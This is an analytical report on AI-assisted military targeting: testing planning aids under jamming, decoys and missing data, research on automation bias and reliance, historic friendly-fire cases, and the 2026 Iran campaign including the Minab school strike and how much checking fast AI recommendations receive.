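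British staff ran their own planning tool, Air Power 4.0, in parallel over a linked network. The squadron's commander called the direct comparison of British and American AI "unparalleled", but neither country appears to have published the result. The commander said in SIGNAL Media's *The ShOC-N Continues To Provide the Rigor* that Maven was highly capable, and that the squadron's detailed analysis was in an after-action report too sensitive to release. Secrecy is easier to defend for Maven than for DASH, because Maven is in use and a list of its weaknesses would help an enemy.

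The US Army's Scarlet Dragon series measured how many people it takes to run a targeting process, which was about 20 with Maven. Because the series ends with live fire, it can also test whether an order reaches a gun and the round lands where the staff intended. However, the organisers know that every target on a range is legitimate, so a hit is weak evidence that the staff could tell a launcher from a fuel truck.

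NATO's STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 adds little to the evidence, because Maven reportedly helped the organisers. The public record includes figures on the quality of plans from DASH, figures on staff numbers from Scarlet Dragon and counts of activity from Capstone. None of these shows how much more often a tool was wrong when its data were jammed, false or missing.

### Adding jamming, decoys and missing data

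An enemy would try to cause all three conditions. Organisers can add them to an exercise if they also keep a true record of events and hide it from the staff. They can put trackers on vehicles and decoys, for example, and save every message before altering it. Jamming real frequencies could interfere with civil aircraft or emergency services, so it is often safer to block or change the signal at the receiver. Organisers should not use false data in any phase with live ammunition.

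| Disruption | How to introduce it | How failure would show | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Shift the reported positions of some friendly aircraft by 20 km | The planner assigns an aircraft that cannot arrive in time | Software flags the implausible jump, and staff check by radio |
| Decoys | Place inflatable launchers, with heaters inside, near real ones | Decoys fill the top of the target list and draw real missiles | Staff ask for a second kind of sensor before nominating targets |
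| Missing data | Withhold all fuel reports from one airfield | The planner uses yesterday's fuel figures without a warning | Software marks the gap, and staff ask the airfield |

The staff should know that disruptions will happen, but not when. If all of them come on the last day, nobody can separate their effects from fatigue. The organisers could divide a four-day exercise into 24 four-hour periods, six of them normal and six for each disruption, in random order. A second staff of similar experience would work through the same periods without the planning aid. With five decisions in each period, the invented results might be:

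| Condition | Sound decisions with the aid | Sound decisions without the aid | Average time with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 6 minutes |
| Jamming | 15 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 6 minutes |
| Decoys | 12 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 6 minutes |
| Missing data | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 14 minutes |

In normal conditions, the staff with the aid does much better, but over all 120 decisions it makes 74 sound ones and the other staff makes 76. The aid's value therefore depends on how often the enemy can interfere. With only one staff of each kind, the organisers cannot trust the exact differences, but they can trace each bad decision to its cause.

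When data were missing, the staff took more than twice as long as usual, which suggests that they had noticed the gap and were filling it by hand. When they faced jamming or decoys, they worked as fast as usual but made worse decisions, so a commander who watched only their speed would have seen nothing wrong. Organisers should therefore record both when the disruption began and when the staff first suspected a problem.

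The organisers should also test how the system recovers when a broken link returns. Hours of delayed messages may arrive at once, and software that sorts them by time of arrival could replace a new position with an old one. The organisers can restore the link in the middle of a busy period and compare the staff's map with the true positions ten minutes later. If the map is still wrong, the staff needs a way to clear the old data, or to keep working from a manual plot until someone has checked the map.

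## How people use recommendations when time is short

A staff that keeps its usual pace while its software gives bad advice has probably not noticed the problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For example, an analyst using a detector meant to find missile launchers over-relies on it by confirming a box around a fuel truck, and under-relies on it by deleting a correct box around a launcher.

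Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which the user follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which the user does nothing because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to discard a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it.

### How a good model can make a worse team

Suppose a detector makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. A reviewer catches five of the ten wrong ones but also rejects 12 of the right ones. The team then decides 83 cases correctly, seven fewer than if it had accepted every recommendation. A reviewer improves on the model's accuracy only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than right ones, and this gets harder as the model improves. If 99% of the recommendations are right and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, rejecting about 0.5% of the right ones cancels the gain.

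A reviewer can lower accuracy and still reduce total harm. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, accepting all 100 recommendations causes 200 units of harm. With the reviewer, five wrong strikes and 12 missed targets cause 112 units.

In experiments, a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). This second gap was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when participants had to choose among fixed options, as an analyst does when confirming a target.

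Whether teaming people with AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. Teams beat both people and the AI when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the machine is wrong.

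A headquarters will most want to buy a detector that is more accurate than its analysts, but the analysts' checks are most likely to lower accuracy when the detector is better than they are. This is a reason to test whether the checks work. The checks are still worth keeping, because some errors do more harm than others and the law of war requires feasible precautions.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since done a similar review for generative AI, and their results resemble those of the full review. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Among the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).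 AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The results also varied too much between experiments to predict what would happen in a particular targeting cell.

### Aids that are sometimes wrong

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested imperfect advice in a simplified targeting task. Eighteen people had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. The software either organised the information or recommended a choice, and it was right 60% or 80% of the time.

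Correct support made people faster than they were without support, but wrong support made them less accurate. At the higher reliability, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrongly organised information, while at the lower reliability both did harm. The researchers concluded that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the raw data. The study's eighteen participants are too few for a precise estimate, but professionals show a similar pattern. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found that reliable automation helped controllers detect conflicts between aircraft better and sooner, and that their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect.

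*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) compared results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid must be at least about 70% reliable to help. Below that level, people did worse with the aid than without it. Performance followed the aid's reliability more closely when people had more work to do, which suggests that busy people rely on an aid to free their attention for other tasks.

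The 70% figure is a useful warning, but it should not become a pass mark. It is an average across tasks in which unaided people varied in skill, and more skilled analysts need a more reliable aid to benefit from it. It also depends on how reliability is measured. The desert classifier described earlier was right about 95% of the time overall, well above 70%, but only 15% of its alerts were real launchers.

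A more reliable model makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Testers therefore have to remeasure the share of mistakes users catch after each major improvement to the model.

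### Seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft, with some features hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomly chose whether the advice was right.

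People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. People who got no practice questions right switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

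But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so taking advice was often sensible. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much. It also can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft.

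In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

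The 8.3% includes cases in which cadets had nothing to switch because their first answer already matched the AI's wrong one. If their first answers were right as often as in practice, 77% of the time, wrong advice overturned about 11% of their correct answers. That is a fairly good result, but the rate is still high if the aircraft is an airliner.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' trials. This figure is probably much too high. Given the number of cadets and rounds, the researchers seem to have counted every trial with AI advice, including those in which the cadet's first answer already matched correct advice and the cadet kept it.

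Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but the experiment cannot show that it does. Members of the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were students earning a few bonus points rather than tired officers in a command post. Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

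Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although in the experiment that description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A reassuring test report can therefore increase reliance on bad advice as well as good, particularly if it leaves out the conditions in which the system failed.

### Serving personnel and time pressure

An experiment with serving personnel found more distrust than blind trust. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026, Journal of Conflict Resolution), 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a replica of a real targeting aid. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

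This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically follow a machine's recommendations. But reluctance doesn't show that they can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, since an officer who distrusts every recommendation will reject both. People may also be more careful when researchers are watching than when a commander is demanding more targets.

Rules may explain the contrast with the reports of 20-second checks on Lavender's output better than psychology does. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting about checks lasting seconds was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, training individual officers to resist automation bias would have changed little, because their commanders decided how much error to accept. The accounts of Lavender conflict too much to settle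 this.

Experiments on the effects of time pressure have produced conflicting results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and with AI advice two weeks later, judging half of the images under a time limit each time. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

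Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts moved further toward the AI's estimate. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate rise in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found people relied more on automation under time pressure, while others found they relied on it less.

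Time pressure can also make an aid more valuable. In an experiment with realistic military intelligence tasks, participants under time pressure produced better assessments with AI text search, summaries and automatic recognition of names than a control group did. These tools help people find and sort evidence without recommending a conclusion, which is consistent with the older finding that organised information is safer than a recommendation.

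The recent experiments confirm that wrong advice misleads even trained people, but not that military users trust machines too much by default or that time pressure always increases over-reliance. A headquarters therefore has to measure how its own reviewers respond to recommendations at the pace they will work in war.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

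That summary probably overstates what the software did. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew still had to identify it. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. An operator had also linked it to a military transponder signal that probably came from another aircraft at the airport.

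The sensor data were right and the main error was human, but the crew seem to have misread the machine rather than distrusted it. Persuading them to trust computers more would therefore not have been enough. The design also made the mistake easier, because operators had to compare successive altitude readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. A clear "climbing" label might have helped more than greater trust.

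The machine made the first error in the 2003 shootdowns by Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents that killed three people. In both, failures of automated tracking and identification combined with human mistakes and an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence system wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its crew fired and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry also thought it likely that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed.

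In April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that a battalion officer ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the missiles launched. The failure was closer to that of an autonomous weapon than to that of a system that only advises people, because readying the launchers let the system fire on the false track without a further human decision.

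Testers could reproduce the conditions of all three accidents. For the Vincennes, they would show the crew correct data in a confusing form during a simulated attack and see whether the crew reads it correctly. For the Patriot cases, they would insert a false track and see whether anyone questions it within a minute, and whether the battery can fire before anyone does.

### The arithmetic of checking

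Suppose ten reviewers at a headquarters work a twelve-hour shift, which gives them 7,200 minutes in total. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations during the shift, they can spend an average of 7.2 minutes on each. If it makes 5,000, they have about 1.4 minutes for each. Such volumes are plausible, since US forces using Maven attacked thousands of targets in Iran in a short period.

These figures are optimistic because they leave out time for eating, reporting to a superior and waiting for images to load. If those activities take three hours of each reviewer's shift, the time per recommendation falls to 5.4 minutes or 1.1 minutes. Recommendations also come in bursts. If 500 of the 1,000 arrive within two hours, the reviewers have only 2.4 minutes for each.

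The number of wrong recommendations that survive checking is

survivors = recommendations × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers accept every right one, the results are:

| Share of wrong recommendations caught | Wrong ones left from 1,000 | Wrong ones left from 5,000 | Wrong share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 50 | 1.1% |
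| 60% | 40 | 200 | 4.3% |
| 30% | 70 | 350 | 7.2% |
| 0% | 100 | 500 | 10% |

The catch rate will probably fall as the volume rises. If it drops from 60% at 7.2 minutes per recommendation to 30% at 1.4 minutes, a fivefold increase in recommendations will raise the number of wrong ones the headquarters acts on from 40 to 350, almost nine times as many.

For 95% of the accepted recommendations to be right, reviewers have to catch at least 53% of the wrong ones. For 99% to be right, they have to catch at least 91% of the wrong ones. If they also reject some right recommendations, they have to catch even more of the wrong ones to reach the same levels.

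No published experiment has measured how often reviewers in a real targeting cell catch AI errors, and rates in other settings vary widely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says that radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *AI Knows Best* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with about 76% for lay participants. Some of them would have been wrong without the AI too, but a control group without AI suggestions did significantly better. A headquarters that assumes its reviewers catch 90% of errors needs evidence from its own staff.

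Adding a second reviewer to every case halves the time each reviewer has. If each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong recommendations, together they catch 75%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and catches only a fifth of the wrong recommendations the first one missed, together they catch 60%.

An aid can also weaken the discussion through which colleagues catch mistakes. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews with a paper checklist. Reviewers should therefore record their judgements separately before comparing them.

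### Which remedies work

Showing the model's confidence is easy, but the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that on average it had no significant effect on team performance. Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding where reviewers spend their time. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations are among the 200 with the lowest scores. The reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of those 200 and 4 minutes on each of the other 800, which uses the same 7,200 minutes. If they catch 90% of the errors in the low-scoring group and 50% of the rest, they miss 18 wrong recommendations, compared with 40 if they catch 60% in both groups.

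Spending less time on high-scoring recommendations depends on the scores being well calibrated in the conditions of use. If the system gives a new decoy high scores, those errors will be in the group that reviewers check least. Reviewers should therefore also give a random sample of high-scoring recommendations the full 20 minutes.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people use AI recommendations. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from generative AI when it provided them. That finding compares results across different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have caused the larger gain. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong,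 and did not improve their accuracy.

Explanations seem to make advice more persuasive, whether or not the advice is right. This helps if officers are rejecting good recommendations, as in the Israeli experiment, but does harm if they are already accepting bad ones. For a targeting cell, an explanation that gives the reviewer evidence to check, such as the original image and its date, is safer than a fluent paragraph about why the object must be a launcher.

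A reviewer who decides before seeing the machine's advice has an independent judgement to compare with it. In the aircraft and pathology experiments, cadets and pathologists decided first, and wrong advice overturned a fairly small share of their correct answers. Errors were far more common among the radiologists and tutors who had the AI's suggestion while forming their judgement. This suggests that deciding first may help, but the tasks and measures differed, and none of these experiments compared the two orders directly. A headquarters could make that comparison by hiding the detector's labels from half of its analysts until they have answered.

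With 1.4 minutes per recommendation, few analysts would have time to study an image, record a judgement and then reconsider it after seeing the advice. The headquarters could require analysts to decide first only when a recommendation could kill people, and show them the advice at once when it only directs a drone to take another picture. Deciding first also cannot reveal a launcher that the detector missed, because analysts judge only the cases that the software shows them.

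Training people on a system's known failures plausibly helps, but the evidence is indirect. The Patriot crew had little practice with false alarms, and the West Point cadets, who had some training in AI, resisted wrong advice better than the public did. But the cadets also differed from the public in other ways, and the training was not randomly assigned. The survey by Horowitz and Kahn also suggests that a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance on it. Although the survey measured general background in AI, not military courses, its finding is a reason to test soldiers before and after the eight-hour Maven course rather than assume the course makes them more careful.

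Such training should cover the detector's specific errors, because a general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help analysts decide which boxes to doubt. Analysts could, for example, study 50 cases in which the detector confused launchers with fuel trucks in haze. Testers can then use new images to check whether the analysts catch more of these errors without rejecting more correct boxes.

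Planted errors, already useful in war games, can also be used during routine work to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a headquarters inserts 50 known errors into the recommendations under review and reviewers catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Commanders can use this rate to tell whether reviewers are becoming careless, which the number of approvals alone would not show. The experiment with recruiters suggests that occasional mistakes may also keep people alert, although it did not test planted errors in a military staff.

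Planting errors in live operations is dangerous because a false target that loses its label could lead to a real strike. The software must block every planted item before it reaches anyone who can order an attack, and testers should try to defeat that block before the headquarters relies on it. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real mistakes. If they are all obvious, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and the headquarters will learn very little.

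## Whether to act on advice there is no time to check

### The pace of the Iran campaign

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best public evidence of how fast a decision-support system can now produce targets for a commander. Central Command used the language model Claude inside Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates while US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Neither account shows how many of those targets planners had already listed before the war.

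Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, contrasted this pace with what the Army teaches. In AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026), he says that a fire-support cell learns to handle 13 or 14 targets a day, and that US forces were striking "more than 1,000 a day, I mean 13,000 in 38 days". A total of 13,000 in 38 days averages about 342 a day. He also compared a single cell with a whole theatre of war. About 25 cells working at the taught pace could handle 342 targets a day, and he didn't say how many cells took part.

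None of these figures shows how long anyone examined a target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that staffs had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days after diplomatic talks collapsed. If so, much of the approval came before the first strike, and the 24-hour figure is a better measure of how fast targets were bombed than of how fast they were checked.

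### What is known about Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so most of the details come from unnamed officials.

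Those officials broadly agree that the error began with an outdated entry in the official target database. The building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the database, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database continued to list the site as military.

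Commanders then missed a chance to catch the error. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts that some records needed checking again, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the school as a target and remained highly confident throughout that it was a military site. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team looked at the site.

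The part AI played is much less clear. No published evidence shows that a model misclassified an image of the school as a barracks, or selected the school without human involvement. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. This is compatible with the other evidence, since Maven could have passed on a target that the old database had labelled as military. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both statements are true, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. Testers could have discovered this before the war by planting one outdated record in the system and seeing whether anything flagged it.

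Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former military officials blame people for the error, and they seem right about the stale record. But their explanation doesn't settle whether fast software encouraged commanders to approve more targets than their staffs could verify. To answer that, the Pentagon would have to publish how long reviewers had for each target and what Maven showed them.

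A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion on 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission also said that US forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, which the accounts of the Pentagon inquiry do not mention. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

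### The September hearing and the checks in Gaza

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, and the commission has no power to legislate. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

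Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had assured a Senate committee of the opposite in the spring, saying, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in reaching them. Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right, since a person may have approved every strike in Iran, but some approvals may have been too quick to catch a mistake.

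The shortest checking times on record come from Gaza. One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender had marked, handled dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that pace, ten officers sharing the work would need about 21 hours to check all 37,000 people reportedly marked. *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* (Batt, 2026) repeats the report that reviewers sometimes confirmed only that the target was male. Such a check could not identify men who had been marked by mistake.

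The Israel Defense Forces dispute this account and say that an analyst independently examines each target. Their public explanation does not include a typical time for that examination, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 20-second figure.

### The case for speed and the case against

Officers who favour speed point out that people can also die because a commander waits. Faster staff work can also give the commander more time to think. If a missile launcher will move in an hour and the staff needs 50 minutes to prepare a strike, the commander has ten minutes to decide. Software that cuts the preparation to ten minutes leaves the commander 50. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, described the Iran campaign in roughly these terms, with AI sorting the data while people made the final decisions. This is a good argument when the target is about to move or troops are under fire,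 provided that the commander spends the 50 minutes on the decision.

Critics such as Batt reply that approving a recommendation within seconds is not reviewing it. If an officer would have approved whatever appeared on the screen, the software has in practice selected the targets, and testers should hold it to the standard for a system that acts without a person. A fair reply is that a general who approves a target in 20 seconds may be relying on hours of work by analysts and lawyers, just as a surgeon relies on a laboratory result without repeating the test. All the independent checking a target receives matters, and the time before the last signature is a poor measure of it. The critics' argument still applies fully where that signature is the only check.

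In *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay instead divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement about what matters, and action. Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, which they argue makes good data and human judgement more valuable. A model can estimate the probability that an object is a launcher, but people have to set the threshold for action by deciding how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed one. They can often do this days in advance, without time pressure.

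The division is harder to keep in practice. Military Times reports that Claude ranked Iranian targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Importance depends on what a commander wants to achieve, and the law requires someone to weigh military advantage against civilian lives. If the report is accurate, the software was drafting a good part of the judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for people. An officer with only a minute to decide is likely to adopt such a draft unchanged.

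Their analysis also supports the more modest position that the answer depends on the task. They expect automation to work where the data are good and the aims are clear, and to be premature where the data are poor. This seems right, at least in that an air-raid siren and an air strike should not be subject to the same rule. But someone still has to decide which tasks are suitable, and a commander who wants speed has a motive to call the data good.

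### Chinese writing on the same problem

Chinese officers and academics have argued for years over whether to act on advice there is no time to check. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes Chinese strategists who expected machines to make combat too fast for human thought to keep up. On that view, an army that insists on checking all the advice it gets will lose to an army that acts on some of it unchecked.

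Doubts about human commanders make acting on unchecked machine advice more attractive. Dennis Blasko (2019), a former US Army attaché in Beijing, collected the Chinese military's criticisms of itself in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*. According to one common slogan, some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. A force that rates its officers this poorly might gain more from a mediocre planning aid than a force with experienced staffs would.

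Other Chinese writers distrust military AI. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found experts worried about data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Journal articles show what people are debating, but they don't show what the Chinese military would do in a war. They suggest that fear of a faster opponent, which American officials often cite as a reason for haste, is common on both sides.

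### Where the saved time goes

Much of the disagreement is about facts that an armed force could measure. Suppose a staff has 400 working hours and needs eight to prepare and check each target by hand, so it can handle 50 targets. If software cuts the work to two hours per target, the commander can approve 200 targets, or keep to 50 and give each six more hours of checking. If 2% of targets are wrong whether prepared by hand or with software, approving 200 produces four wrong strikes instead of one, while keeping to 50 with the extra checking might produce none.

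In the opening of the Iran campaign, most of the saved time seems to have gone into more strikes. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and CNN's sources say commanders bypassed alerts because they were in a hurry. But the order for an overwhelming first assault would have put pressure on any staff, and without Maven the same staff might have checked even less. A force could settle whether the software reduces checking by recording how many minutes people spend examining each approved target before and after adopting it.

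Such records may not exist. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used (Hehir 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*).

### Whether hurried people do better alone

Supporters of the software often compare it with a tired officer who has a minute to decide. That is the right comparison, but the public figures don't measure it. Military Times reports that Maven is correct in about 60% of its identifications. Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), in Bloomberg, gave the same figure for Maven and 84% for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, who were identifying tanks. The system has changed since then, and the soldiers' score doesn't show how well they would do under fire. Experiments on automation bias don't settle the comparison either, because the effect of time pressure varies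 between experiments.

At Minab, people working without software would have had the same wrong record and might well have approved the school too. But they would probably have approved fewer targets that week, which would have left more time for the alerts.

A shortage of time also affects people more than programs. Military Times reported that the school had its own website and was active on social media. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. A program could do that for 1,000 targets in the time an analyst needs for a few. Commanders who have no time to check a recommendation themselves may still have time for an automated check, as long as it uses different data.

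### Whether the error can be undone

A wrong strike cannot be undone, whereas soldiers sent to a shelter by a false alarm can leave it. In Minab there was almost no time to limit the harm. According to Just Security, after the first missile the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

Holding fire can also do irreversible harm, because a launcher that gets away may kill people an hour later. A naval compound, by contrast, will usually still be there tomorrow, so analysts were sensible to update the records of mobile targets first. The mistake was to strike the fixed sites before anyone had updated the records for those sites. Planners might answer that a surprise attack works only once and that officers leave a headquarters after the first bomb falls. This is a reason to verify important headquarters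 early, but a weak one for hitting an unverified building on the first day.

### Missile defence, target nomination and nuclear warning

These considerations give different answers for different tasks.

| Task | Time to decide | If the advice is wrong and people act | If it is right and they don't | Reasonable use of unchecked advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds to minutes | A wasted interceptor, or a friendly or civilian aircraft shot down | Deaths at the target | Sound the alarm at once; fire only within limits set beforehand |
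| Target nomination | Usually hours or days, minutes for some mobile targets | Deaths that nobody can reverse | Often another chance, though not always | Look again, and do not strike |
| Nuclear warning | Minutes | Possibly a nuclear war | Loss of some weapons and perhaps of leaders | Alert people, and never launch |

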